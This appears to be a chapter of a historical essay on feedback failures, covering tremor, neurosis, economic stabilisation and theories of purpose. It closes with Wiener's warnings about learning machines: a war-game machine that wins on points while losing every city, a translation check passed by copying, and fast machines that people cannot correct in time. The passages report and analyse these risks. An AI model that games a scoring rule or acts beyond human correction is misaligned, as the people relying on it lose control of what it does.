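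Vision still matters, since according to Kakei and colleagues, intention tremor gets worse when patients follow a visible target and lessens when they move to a remembered one. Perhaps each glance at the target prompts a new correction, and each correction sets off a few quick swings because the braking comes late. This would also help explain why the shaking grows near the target, where people make most of their visual corrections. None of these studies directly tested whether visual correction and late braking combine in this way.

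### A rhythm in the brain

Some cerebellar tremor may not come from a loop through the limb. Kakei and colleagues propose that two circuits produce two kinds of shaking. The first runs between the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex and carries the forward model. Damage to this circuit makes predictions late and inaccurate. Because the errors vary from moment to moment, the corrections vary too, which produces the irregular shaking that Holmes saw when his patients reached for something.

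The other circuit includes the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends signals to the cerebellum. Electrical junctions between these cells let them fire in unison, but signals from the cerebellar nuclei normally weaken the junctions. Kakei and colleagues suggest that when an injury removes these weakening signals, the olive becomes a pacemaker and drives a regular tremor. The drug harmaline makes olive cells fire together, and mice given it begin to shake within five minutes. Fibres from both circuits run through the superior cerebellar peduncle, so an injury there could cause both kinds of tremor in the same patient.

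Experiments on mice confirm that a rhythm from the cerebellum is enough to shake a limb. *Cerebello-Thalamo-Cortical Network Dynamics in the Harmaline Rodent Model of Essential Tremor* cites work in which researchers stimulated the interpositus nucleus rhythmically and the mice shook at the same frequency. *Purkinje cell misfiring generates high-amplitude action tremors* traces tremor in mice to an abnormal pattern of firing in the cerebellum's output. Neither result shows that patients with intention tremor have such a rhythm.

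One experiment suggests that the monkeys' tremor did not need the olive as a pacemaker. *Participation of the principal olivary nucleus in neocerebellar motor control* reports that cooling the main part of a monkey's olive produced a tremor of three to five swings a second, much like the effect of cooling the dentate nucleus. Cooling reduces the olive's signals, so it should have lessened the tremor if the olive were driving it.

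The regularity of a tremor may also be a poor guide to its source. Vilis and Hore noticed that the same cooling caused fairly regular swings when the monkey held the handle, which restricted movement mainly to the elbow, and irregular swings when it reached freely for apple. A doctor who saw only the regular swings might have guessed that a pacemaker caused them.

Other experimenters cut the sensory nerves that carry feedback from the arm. Derek Denny-Brown reported that this abolished cerebellar tremor in monkeys, but C. N. Liu and W. W. Chambers reported that a tremor remained if they forced the animals to make aimed movements. In 1977 Vilis and Hore doubted that the remaining tremor was the same one. By 1980 they favored the view that the nervous system contains several loops, some entirely within the brain, and that different injuries can make different loops unstable. That may well be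 true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a tremor that survives the loss of one loop can always be attributed to another.

Hore's later work with Didier Flament didn't settle the question either. They found that tremor after dentate cooling differed between isotonic conditions, where the limb could move, and isometric ones, where it could not. The review *The mystery of the cerebellum* takes this as a hint that signals from the limb modify a rhythm that starts in the brain. In his thesis, *A Kinematic And Electromyographic Study*, Flament blamed both misplaced responses to stretch and disordered commands from the brain.

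A single patient can also have more than one kind of shaking. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation for postural tremor caused by hyperthermia-induced cerebellar dysfunction*, electrical stimulation of the thalamus, a relay between the cerebellum and the cortex, reduced the tremor a patient had while holding a posture, but not the shaking during movement or at the end of a reach.

### What remains of the 1940s diagnoses

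The best-supported part of the cyberneticians' account is that the tremor arises in a feedback loop through the body. In experiments on elbow tremor in monkeys with a cooled cerebellum, this idea passed tests that could have counted against it, including the one with added weight. Wiener and his colleagues had much less evidence when they proposed it. But they wrote of purpose tremor as if it had one cause, and the experiments on the inferior olive and on monkeys without sensation in the arm leave room for several.

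The 1943 diagnosis of "inadequately damped" feedback has held up better than the 1948 diagnosis of "excessive" feedback. A brake applied late takes less energy out of a swing, and one held too long starts another swing, so a timing fault can look like a lack of damping. Excessive gain does not work as a general explanation, given the evidence from the monkeys and the ataxia patients. One can still call a normal gain excessive when the arm is controlled without predictions, but the fault is then in the timing, as it was with Wiener's steering engine.

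The cyberneticians had also written about prediction, but they did not suggest that a cerebellar patient might have lost the ability to predict. Their suggestion that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback now looks too narrow, because Cao and colleagues found a larger extra delay in the patients' feedforward control than in their feedback control.

Researchers still disagree about whether faulty prediction is the main problem in cerebellar disease. As *Disentangling acute motor deficits and adaptive responses* explains, some think patients mainly fail to allow for the force that movement at one joint exerts on the next, while others think patients' muscles don't produce enough force. Patients who have been ill for years have also learned ways to cope, so it is hard to separate the original fault from their adjustments.

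## How was the idea extended to minds, economies and governments?

By the end of the 1940s, cyberneticians were applying feedback to neurosis and to society, though neurologists had not yet settled the cause of tremor. Economists took up the idea in the 1950s. An observer can see what a trembling hand is reaching for and count its swings, but in these new cases someone first had to define the goal, the error, the gain and the delay.

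### McCulloch and the reversed reflex

Warren McCulloch, an American psychiatrist who studied nerve circuits, and the logician Walter Pitts wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that negative feedback has one "intrinsic disease", which is that it stops being negative. They described every feedback system by its closed path, the time a signal takes to go round it, and its gain, which is the size of the returning disturbance relative to the original. They thought feedback could regulate only with a gain below one, but Nyquist's amplifiers had shown that this rule is too strict.

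In *Physiological Processes Underlying Psychoneuroses*, a lecture to psychiatrists, McCulloch traced causalgia to a reflex that protects the temperature of a limb. Causalgia is a burning pain that can follow an injury that damages a nerve without cutting it through. When someone puts a hand in very hot water, fine nerve fibres carry pain and heat signals to the spinal cord. Sympathetic nerves, which control the blood vessels, then divert blood away from the skin, so that less heat passes into the hand. The goal is the hand's proper temperature, and the error is the departure from that temperature, as signalled by the fibres.

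The injury lets signals leak between neighbouring fibres. Outgoing impulses in the sympathetic nerves now set off incoming impulses in the pain fibres, which trigger more outgoing impulses, so the feedback becomes positive. If each trip around the circuit multiplied the activity by 1.5, it would grow from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25 and so on until the circuit reached its maximum. McCulloch argued that the activity then stays at that maximum and declines only slowly, through fatigue, so a light touch hurts as much as a hot iron.

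This failure differs from hunting because the activity in McCulloch's circuit climbs to a limit and stays there instead of swinging past a goal. Shortening the delay can cure hunting, but it would only make this circuit reach its limit sooner.

McCulloch had some direct evidence for the leak. In 1944 Ragnar Granit stimulated the sympathetic fibres to a cat's limb and recorded impulses returning to the spinal cord, but only after he had crushed the nerve. The surgeon Earl Walker cut a patient's sympathetic nerves from the spinal cord but left them connected to the arm. The patient's pain disappeared, and for several days Walker could bring it back by stimulating the severed nerves. These results support the idea that the sign of the feedback changed, although neither man measured the gain or delay of the whole loop.

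McCulloch then proposed that every neurosis has a similar circuit in the brain at its core. Any reminder of a distressing event would start the circuit, which would always produce the same response. The patient's other memories would still exist, but he could not reach them, because the stimuli that used to call them up would now trigger the neurotic response. McCulloch thought this was what psychoanalysts meant by the unconscious.

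He did not say what goal such a circuit normally serves, or how anyone could measure its error. D. A. Pond, a doctor in the audience, raised a related objection. He could see how an injured nerve might produce positive feedback, but not what would cause it in an undamaged brain. McCulloch had offered one answer in his lecture, that repeated activity can raise a circuit's gain until it sustains itself. He cited Howard Liddell's experiments on sheep and goats, which heard a metronome and then received a barely perceptible shock. With one minute between trials, the animals became stiff and their pulses slowed; with four minutes, they trembled or pawed and their pulses quickened. The disturbance could last at least five years.

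McCulloch took this to mean that the timing of the stimulus determines the kind of neurosis, much as a feedback loop responds most strongly at certain frequencies. But a loop that resonates once a minute needs a delay of tens of seconds. The nerve loops that physiologists had measured take less than a tenth of a second, and McCulloch did not identify a slower one.

McCulloch's treatment results are also hard to interpret. Carbon dioxide makes nerve cells harder to excite, so a few dozen breaths of it might stop a self-sustaining circuit. Of 117 patients whose treatment had ended some four years earlier, 79 were still well. But McCulloch reported no untreated group for comparison, and he admitted that the doctor, the mask and the loss of consciousness would have affected patients by suggestion. The gas also made severe anxiety and causalgia worse, even though causalgia was the condition for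 which he had the best evidence of a circuit.

### Wiener's circulating memories

Wiener began his chapter on psychopathology in *Cybernetics* by saying that he was not a psychiatrist. He warned that anyone who traced a particular mental illness to a particular fault in the brain's computing did so at their own risk.

Wiener suggested that the brain holds some memories as signals travelling around closed chains of nerve cells. These signals normally die out, but if they draw in more and more cells, they may take up so much of the brain that the patient has no room for ordinary thought. Wiener thought this might happen in the "malignant worry" of an anxiety neurosis. A worry that began as a small accident could then enter permanent memory and become much harder to remove.

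A circulating memory of this kind has no target, so it has no error and cannot overshoot. It does harm by using up capacity that other activities need, even if the signal circulates steadily. It also calls for a different remedy. Wiener compared it with a computing machine stuck in a circular process, which operators first try to clear of all its information. If that fails, they shake the machine or give it a large electrical pulse, and as a last resort they disconnect part of it. He saw sleep as the brain's nearest equivalent to clearing and compared the harsher remedies with shock treatment and lobotomy. He had little sympathy with the fashion for lobotomy, remarking that it made patients easier to look after, but that killing them would make this easier still.

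Wiener used a telephone exchange to explain why a breakdown might come suddenly. Suppose a call must pass through five switching stages. If each stage succeeds 98 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of calls get through. If each succeeds 87 per cent of the time, only half do. A modest rise in traffic can therefore ruin the service. Wiener expected the longest chains of nerve cells to fail first, which would explain why the most complex mental abilities suffer early in a breakdown.

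He measured neither the length of these chains nor the traffic in them. He noted that a circulating memory vanishes at death, so a pathologist could not find it. That fitted the failure of pathologists to find anything distinctive in the brains of people with schizophrenia, but it also meant that their findings could not test the idea.

### Ashby's homeostat

Loops that work well separately can still fail together. McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of swallowing and breathing in, which would be fatal if done at the same moment, so one has to stop the other. They also described rats, deprived of both food and sex, that preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. No single scale of value can produce that circle of preferences. In such cases every loop may have a suitable gain and delay, and the fault lies in how the loops are connected.

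W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a machine that could change its own connections. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes its four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The goal was for every magnet to point to its central position, and the error was a magnet's angle from that position. Each unit sent the others a current roughly proportional to its error. These currents pushed the other magnets, so moving one magnet disturbed them all.

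One setting fixed how much of each current reached the magnet, which is a form of gain, and another fixed the direction of the push. With some combinations of settings, the magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, but with others, each push made the next one larger and the magnets swung away.

Ashby then added a rotary switch to each unit. When a magnet strayed about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position. This gave the unit new settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnet came back within its limits. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, so the machine had 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

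In one test, Ashby let a single unit act on itself and then reversed its output, so that its negative feedback became positive. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved, and the first new setting brought the magnet back. When he reversed the output again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. Ashby contrasted this with an automatic pilot connected backwards, which would roll an aeroplane further in the wrong direction until it crashed. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but it would change its connections once the roll became large enough.

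Ashby claimed that an ultrastable pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". This is true only if the pilot finds a stable setting before the aeroplane crashes. If half of all settings are stable, a machine needs two tries on average, but if it must get twenty such choices right at once, it needs about a million. Ashby recognised that larger systems needed more than blind search, and he spent much of the rest of his book on the problem.

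The homeostat also cannot detect hunting. Its switches move only when a magnet passes its limit, so the machine can escape from a runaway but cannot distinguish a steady swing from success. A magnet that swung forever between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right would never trigger a change.

Because Ashby could set the connections himself and record every movement, he had better data than McCulloch or Wiener had for the mind. His case that animals work the same way is weaker. He cited a rat that received shocks through the floor of its box. It jumped, squealed and bit the bars until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the current, and after about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. He also cited *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When carmine grains drift into its mouth, it usually bends away, then reverses the current of water, then contracts into its tube, and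 finally swims off. This looks more like a fixed series of responses, starting with the one that takes the least effort, than a random search.

Ashby also argued that such animals must be ultrastable. If an animal behaves regularly in one way and then regularly in another, something inside it must have held one value and then switched to another. This is a fair inference, but it doesn't show that the switch was random or that leaving a safe range caused it.

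### Phillips and the late stimulus

Economists already had theories of boom and slump, some of which relied on delay, as explanations of hunting did. In *The Mechanism of Economic Systems* (1953), Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, showed how to treat such theories with the methods of control engineering. One feedback loop arises because one person's spending is another's income. If people spend three quarters of any extra income, someone who receives an extra £1 spends 75p, which becomes income for someone else, and so on, until total income has risen by £4. This is positive feedback, but it settles because each round is smaller than the last. Similarly, a £1 fall in spending can reduce total income by £4.

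The economist A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an engineer, asked how a government should offset such a fall. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), the goal is a desired level of production, and the error is the gap between that level and actual production. The government corrects the error by raising or lowering demand. Bueno explains in *Stabilization Policy Debate, Control Theory and System Dynamics Methodology* that the correction can combine the same three terms as the industrial controllers that Bennett dates to 1939: the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The strength of each response is its gain. Delays occur between a decision and its effect on demand, and between a change in demand and a change in production.

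The accumulated total is useful because a response to the present error alone never quite eliminates it. As production recovers, the correction shrinks, and both settle before the shortfall is gone. A response to the accumulated total keeps growing until the shortfall is gone, but it may overshoot. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* illustrates this with a car's speed controller. If the car cannot hold 60 on the way up a hill, the controller may take it to 80 on the other side.

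A simple version of Phillips's model shows the effect on an economy. Demand suddenly falls by 1 unit, and without any policy production would end up 4 units below the goal. Production follows demand with a lag of three months, and government action takes effect with a lag of six months. For each unit of production lost over a year, the government aims to add half a unit of demand. With production measured from the goal and time in years,

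rate of change of production = 4 × (extra government demand − 1 − production/4)

rate of change of extra government demand = 2 × (half the accumulated shortfall − extra government demand)

The numbers are round ones chosen for illustration, not measurements of any country.

| Years after the fall | Production compared with the goal | Extra government demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
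| 3 | +1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | +1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −1.2 | 0.5 |

The government needs to add 1 unit of demand to replace what the economy has lost. Production returns to its goal after about two and a half years, but by then the government is adding 1.6 units, so production keeps rising. The stimulus is strong in the third year, when production is already too high, and weak in the sixth, when production is too low. The policy limits the worst shortfall to 2.2 units instead of 4, but it also turns a single fall in demand into a cycle of a little over five years, in which each full swing is about 58 per cent as large as the one before.

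If the government responded twice as strongly, each swing would be about 39 per cent larger than the last. If it kept the original gain but its action took effect at once, each swing would be only 9 per cent as large as the last. Keeping the six-month lag but also adding half a unit of demand for each unit of the present shortfall would reduce each swing to less than 3 per cent of the last, even though the total response would be stronger. The strength of the correction therefore doesn't explain the oscillation by itself, as was also true of the ship that needed two feedbacks.

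Bueno simulated Phillips's model with policies that respond to both the present and the accumulated error. With the single production lag of the 1954 paper, stronger policies worked better. When he replaced that lag with the three successive lags of Phillips's 1957 paper, the strongest policy made production swing more and more widely. Phillips concluded in 1957 that a correction should begin to act quickly, even if its full effect takes a long time. If a long wait is unavoidable, the effect should be "gradual rather than sudden". This agrees with Wiener's stability test, in which a pure delay allowed less gain than any of the lags.

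Bueno compares this with the Beer Game, a management exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which players order stock that takes time to arrive. A player who is short of beer orders more, then orders again while the shelves are still empty, without allowing for the beer already on its way. When all the orders arrive, the player has too much stock. The game is useful evidence because the organisers know the delays and can record every order, which nobody could do for a whole economy.

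The evidence for real economies is much thinner. Bueno notes that shrinking stocks of goods accounted for 59 per cent of the fall in American output in the recession of 1990–91. This suggests that stock adjustments matter in a recession, but not that they overshot because of a delay or that government policy caused the swing. He also cautions that such simplified models do not apply directly to actual economies. Phillips later worked on ways to estimate such models from data.

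Later economists raised the more basic objection that firms and households try to anticipate the government, whereas a motor responds the same way whether or not its controller is about to change the current. A firm or household that expects a stimulus next year may invest now or put off a purchase. A new policy can therefore change the gains and lags that the government relied on when designing it. Bueno reports that economists largely gave up control theory for game theory, which treats the public as players with plans of their own. He thinks they went too far, because producing goods still takes time, no matter what people expect.

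### Deutsch's four quantities

The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied the same vocabulary to governments in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He compared a government to a system pursuing a moving target and described its task with four quantities. Load is how far and how fast the target moves. Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and acting on it. Gain is how much the government changes its behaviour in response, and lead is how far ahead it can accurately predict the target's position. In Deutsch's account, a government is more likely to succeed when load and lag are small and lead is large. More gain helps up to a point, after which it may do harm.

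School building shows how load, lag and lead fit together. Suppose the number of children rises by 10,000 a year (the load) and a new school opens five years after the count that justified it (the lag). If the ministry builds for the children it has counted, it will always be 50,000 places short. If it can accurately forecast the number of children three years ahead (the lead), the shortage falls to 20,000.

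Now suppose that the number of children stops rising when schools are still 50,000 places short. If the ministry orders 50,000 places every year until the first schools open, it will have ordered 250,000, five times as many as it needs. Each order matches that year's shortage, but the ministry, like the player in the Beer Game, has forgotten what it has already ordered. A lower gain would reduce the surplus but leave some children without a school for longer. Keeping a record of schools under construction would avoid both problems.

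The example works because everyone agrees on the goal and can count the error. For foreign policy or public order, there may be no agreed measure of how far the government is from its goal, and without one nobody can calculate its gain either. Deutsch offered the four quantities mainly as questions to ask about governments, and he did not measure them as an engineer measures a motor. They can still help an official see that a faster response and a better forecast are partly interchangeable, but not work out how strong a response would start the system oscillating.

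### Wiener's doubts about society

Fifteen years before Deutsch's book, Wiener had discouraged this kind of extension in the last chapter of *Cybernetics*. Some of his friends hoped that the new methods would bring society under the same kind of control as machines, but he thought this hope was false for two reasons.

His first reason was that large societies have few effective feedbacks to analyse. He saw in them an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes", meaning processes that keep conditions steady. Wiener rejected the belief, held by many Americans, that free competition was such a process because it would bring prices to a stable level. He argued that a market is a game, and according to the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944, games with many players usually have no settled outcome. Players form alliances, and someone always stands to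 gain by betraying them.

This argument is weaker than Wiener's tone suggests. He gave no data on prices, and real markets could reach a single stable result even if the theory does not predict one. He also admitted that the theory assumes perfectly clever and ruthless players, who are rare.

Wiener's point about communication is stronger. In a small town, neighbours soon learn who cheats and can make his life uncomfortable, so the town has working feedback. A large society has to rely on newspapers, radio and schools for information. These sources do the job of the telltales in the railway signal tower, but their owners have interests of their own. If the owners profit from a false report, the public may act on the wrong error, even if it responds quickly and with good judgment. Wiener considered control of the means of communication the most important force that keeps a society from regulating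 itself.

Wiener's second reason was that social data are too poor for the analysis. Studying the stock market may move it, whereas astronomers do not disturb the stars by observing them. Social records are also short compared with the changes that interest people, and conditions soon change. Wiener concluded that social science could never supply as much reliable information as natural science, and that much of the subject would have to be left to historians.

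McCulloch and Pitts were more hopeful. They pointed out that Wiener's own statistical methods could detect feedback in a society, and estimate its lags, by comparing how different records rise and fall over time. They agreed that this would require long runs of data, which would take years to collect.

Economic oscillations are so much slower than those in muscle that studying them would probably take much longer than a few years. At the 13.9 beats a second that Wiener and Rosenblueth calculated for the cat's thigh muscle, one minute of clonus contains about 830 cycles. To observe as many four-year business cycles, an economist would need more than 3,000 years of records. The banks, factories and taxes in the loop would have changed long before then.

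## How can failed pursuit of a goal be told apart from pursuit of a wrong one?

Anyone who applies feedback to a neurosis or an economy must first decide what its goal is. A machine's builder can say what the machine is for. But if a machine hunts forever and never arrives at its goal, an observer who saw only its movements might conclude that swinging was the goal.

### The final condition that never comes

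Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined the goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that homes on a ship is purposeful because a successful run ends with the two in the same place. A clock has a use but is not purposeful, because its hands move towards no final condition.

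By this definition a hunting rudder looks more like the clock than the torpedo. Yet in the same paper a machine that overshoots a moving light misses its goal, so it must have one. The difference must lie in the words "directed to", which the paper explains only by "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that this was vague, but replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. That may settle the matter for the patient who spills his water, because he can tell the doctor that he meant to drink it, but not for a rudder, which can't report an intention.

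Another difficulty is that their closing definition limits teleological behaviour, their term for purpose guided by feedback, to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. But they had explained overshooting as feedback that becomes positive at certain frequencies. Read strictly, the definition means that a machine stops being teleological when it starts to hunt, so hunting can't count as a failure to achieve its purpose.

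An observer can tell failed pursuit of a goal from pursuit of a wrong one by measuring how the machine responds to slow changes. A hunting machine's feedback is positive at the frequency of its swings but remains negative for slow changes, so the machine still opposes a slow drift away from its target even while swinging around it.

### Scheffler's two objections

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler criticised the 1943 definition in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). One of his objections, that of the missing goal-object, is that the definition requires a relation to another object, which may not exist. A man can search his house for keys that a thief has already taken, and a torpedo can search for a ship that has left. Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and the missing keys send none.

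Scheffler's other objection concerns a goal that exists but is never reached. If the goal is whatever final condition the object reaches, then a torpedo that misses and sinks had the seabed as its goal, and no purposeful act can fail. If the goal is a condition the torpedo didn't reach, we need something other than the outcome to identify it, because the torpedo also failed to reach countless other places.

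Hunting makes this objection harder to answer. A torpedo may miss by chance, but a machine that hunts oscillates every time, and a regular outcome is usually good evidence of a goal.

### Tendencies across many circumstances

One answer is to look at what a system would do on many occasions, not just what it does on one. Ernest Nagel developed this approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Roughly, a system is directed towards a state if changes in one part of it make up for changes elsewhere that would otherwise take it out of that state. A heating system with its thermostat set to 20 degrees burns more oil on a cold day and less on a sunny one. If a storm breaks a window and the hall stays at 15, the system still tends towards 20 despite that one failure. The approach also covers cases where the target is absent, since the torpedo would have hit a ship if there had been one.

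Hunting is a counterexample to this reply as it stands, because no unusual obstacle causes it. The room with the delayed thermometer, whose air conditioner is limited to 12 degrees a step, ends up in the same cycle whether it starts with a large error or a small one. If what a system tends to do across many circumstances reveals its goal, then this room's goal is the cycle.

A defender of Nagel could count altered versions of the machine among the circumstances. The room settles at its set temperature with any gain below 1. But swapping two wires is as small a change as turning down the gain, and it makes the machine drive the room away from the set temperature. The defender must already know the goal to call one change a repair and the other damage. The ship that needed two feedbacks is a harder case for the defender, because its first design hunts at every gain.

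### A setting inside the machine

Another reply places the goal inside the system. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* uses the example of a man looking for misplaced car keys, and argues that past experience guides the search, not a future event. The man remembers his keys and compares what he finds with the memory, so he can search for them even though a thief has them. In a thermostat, the dial setting plays the same role as the memory. It is set to 20 now, whether or not the hall ever reaches that temperature, so this reply answers both of Scheffler's objections.

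When a steering engine hunts, its goal is still the wheel's angle, because its linkage responds to that angle and no part of the engine holds a set size or rhythm for the swings. If the helmsman turns the wheel from 0 to 10 degrees, the swings shift to centre on about 10 degrees.

The drawback is that someone has to open the machine, which the 1943 paper's method was meant to avoid, and then recognise the part that holds the goal. Watt's governor has no dial, and the speed it maintains depends on the balls, rods and linkage together. Wiener's light-seeking cart contains no description of a lamp, only a circuit that steers until its two photocells receive equal light. In a dark room the photocells already receive equal light, so the circuit registers no error, although an onlooker would say that the cart had failed to find a lamp.

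### Powers's test

The American control theorist William Powers wanted psychologists to find such internal goals from the outside. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that a control system varies its actions to control what it senses. He used the term "reference signal" for the value the system maintains, and considered this another name for purpose. This idea leads to a test in which an experimenter disturbs some variable and works out how far it should move if nothing resists. If the system's own actions cancel most of the disturbance, the experimenter has found what the system controls, or something closely tied to it.

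Suppose a rat gets one pellet of food for every ten presses of a lever and presses 20 times a minute, which brings it two pellets. The experimenter wants to know whether it is trying to press the lever or to get food. Powers's equations give

presses per minute = presses needed per pellet × (preferred pellets per minute − free pellets per minute)

If the experimenter drops one free pellet a minute, the rat should press only ten times a minute. With two free pellets, it should stop. If each pellet takes 20 presses instead of ten, and none are free, it should press 40 times a minute. The pressing varies from 0 to 40 times a minute while the food stays at two pellets a minute, so the rat controls the food. Powers thought published observations fitted this pattern, though he expected exceptions when a schedule demanded extreme effort.

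He also tested people, who used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen. The loop gain, the strength of a signal after one trip round the loop, was typically at least 30, with a minus sign because the feedback was negative. At −30, a disturbance that would otherwise move the bar 31 units moves it only 1.

Powers assumed that the system settles quickly after each disturbance, so his analysis as stated doesn't cover a hunting machine. He inferred that feedback in animals must usually be negative, partly because animals rarely oscillate out of control.

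His own equations suggest how to extend the test. He described a system that, at each step, moves its output only part of the way towards the value determined by the present error. In this example, the loop gain is −30, the reference is 0, and a steady push would shift the measured quantity by 31 units if unopposed.

| Part of the way moved at each step | Measured quantity, step by step |
|---|---|
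| 3.2% | 31, 1, 1, 1 |
| 5% | 31, −15.5, 10.1, −4.0, settling at 1 |
| 6.5% | 31, −29, 31, −29, without end |
| 8% | 31, −43.4, 66.7, growing |

In every row, the quantity would settle at 1 if it came to rest. The reference, the push and the loop gain determine that value, and the step size determines only whether the machine settles there. An experimenter can therefore test a machine that hunts steadily by applying a lasting push and averaging the quantity over whole swings.

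Suppose someone opens a window in the room whose temperature keeps swinging, so that it loses 2.4 degrees every ten minutes. With the air conditioner off, the temperature would at first fall by more than 14 degrees an hour. With it on, the temperature keeps swinging, but its average settles only about 3 degrees below the set temperature. Now suppose the window stays shut and someone fits a weaker air conditioner, which can change the temperature by only 6 degrees in a step. The swings shrink to half their size, and no part of the machine measures their size or acts to restore it. The machine opposes a lasting change in the average temperature but not in the size of the swings, so its goal is the set temperature.

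The test can also give the opposite answer. If a clockmaker builds a device that measures a pendulum's swing and supplies more power whenever the swing shrinks, the device controls the size of the swing.

This extended test works for hunting because a lasting push is the slowest possible disturbance, and the machine's feedback is still negative for slow changes. However, the average can shift if the machine pushes harder in one direction than the other. If the swings grow until the machine breaks, the experimenter may have no time to take an average and will have to look for a setting inside the machine.

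### An error for whom?

Even a perfect test of what a system controls does not show whether anyone wanted it to control that. Powers described a pilot who holds the artificial horizon, an instrument that shows the aeroplane's tilt, above its centre mark. An experimenter who expects level flight sees an error, but the pilot may be descending deliberately.

The pilot's response to a disturbance can distinguish the two cases. If gusts move the horizon and he cannot bring it back, his control is poor, and practice or a better instrument may help. If he quickly returns it to the same place above the mark after every gust, his control is good, and improving it would only hold the horizon more firmly where the experimenter doesn't want it. As Powers pointed out, the experimenter can then only stop and persuade the pilot to aim for something else.

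The same applies to a thermostat that someone has set to 30 by mistake. It may hold the hall at 30 without overshooting, so its error is zero even though the household is too hot.

### When the purpose is the fault

According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener described this kind of failure in an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, soon after *Cybernetics* appeared. He predicted that machines would do as people asked, "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

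By 1960 Wiener could discuss a real learning machine, a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Such a program scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as the pieces it would gain and its freedom to move, and plays the highest-scoring move. From time to time it reviews past games and changes the weights to those that best separate wins from losses. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly beat the people who had programmed them.

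Learning changed the checkers program's weights but not its goal of winning. This is safe in checkers because the rules define a win completely. Wiener worried about war, where no rules define a win. He thought it quite possible that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Those machines would have to learn from war games, because they could not learn from real nuclear wars.

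Suppose a war game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and deducts nothing for cities lost at home. A machine playing for points will choose a plan that destroys ten bases and loses every city over one that destroys eight and loses none, because the first scores 10 and the second scores 8. Wiener called such a result a "nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything the country cares about.

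This machine finds the highest score and stays with it, without hunting. Less delay, more damping or better prediction can cure hunting, but here they would only make the machine carry out the disastrous plan more reliably. The remedy is to change the scoring. Wiener returned to this point in the chapter on learning machines he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, warning against programming a machine for victory without knowing what one means by victory.

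### The monkey's paw

Wiener explained the danger with *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, which he summarised in 1960 and told more fully in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A soldier back from India shows a family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the son's factory tells the parents that their son has been killed in an accident, and that the company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish for their son to return. That night they hear a knock and somehow know that it is their son, but not in the flesh. They use the last wish to send him away.

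The paw grants the first wish to the exact pound, so in a controller's terms there is no error left to correct. It never occurred to the father that he needed to say the money must not come through his son's death. Wiener concluded that magic is "singularly literal-minded" and expected automation to be the same, particularly when the machines learn.

The story of the monkey's paw exaggerates the danger of literal machines in one way. In Wiener's own telling, a holy man gave the paw its power to show that defying fate is foolish, so he meant its owners to suffer. A machine that is merely literal is not built to favor a fatal accident over a forgotten savings account as a source of money. An incomplete purpose becomes dangerous when the harmful method is also the quickest, cheapest or highest-scoring one, as in the war game, where defending cities earns no points. This need not be true of every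 task, and Wiener did not try to say how common such tasks are.

Wiener used machine translation to illustrate why it is hard to avoid this problem by stating a purpose in full. A machine that learns to translate needs a standard for a good translation, either a complete set of rules or a person who can judge the result, and he did not believe that linguists could supply the rules. He suggested a partial check in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and a reader compares the result with the original. He called this check necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that copied the English text unchanged would pass it without producing any Danish.

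### People who correct a machine too late

Wiener's best-known warning is about machines that people can't effectively interrupt because they act too quickly and irrevocably. People who use such a machine, he warned, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They have to get the purpose right beforehand because they will have no chance to correct it afterwards. When people can watch the machine and step in, a rougher statement of the purpose may be good enough.

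In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong, so the feedback "goes through us". The father in the story cannot do this, because he learns the consequences of his wish only after it has come true.

In his 1960 article, Wiener explained why being able to stop a machine isn't enough. He wrote that "human action is a feedback action", so a person also needs information that it is time to stop. He compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, another name for the tabes dorsalis that he had described in *Cybernetics*. Like that patient's sound muscles, an off switch is useless without information to guide it. This comparison fits the supervisor better than one with the cerebellar patient would, because the supervisor's correction comes too late or not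 at all, rather than too strongly.

One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. After six months the owner has about 7 million unsold bottles. If he had counted the stock every week, he would have found the problem when he had 280,000.

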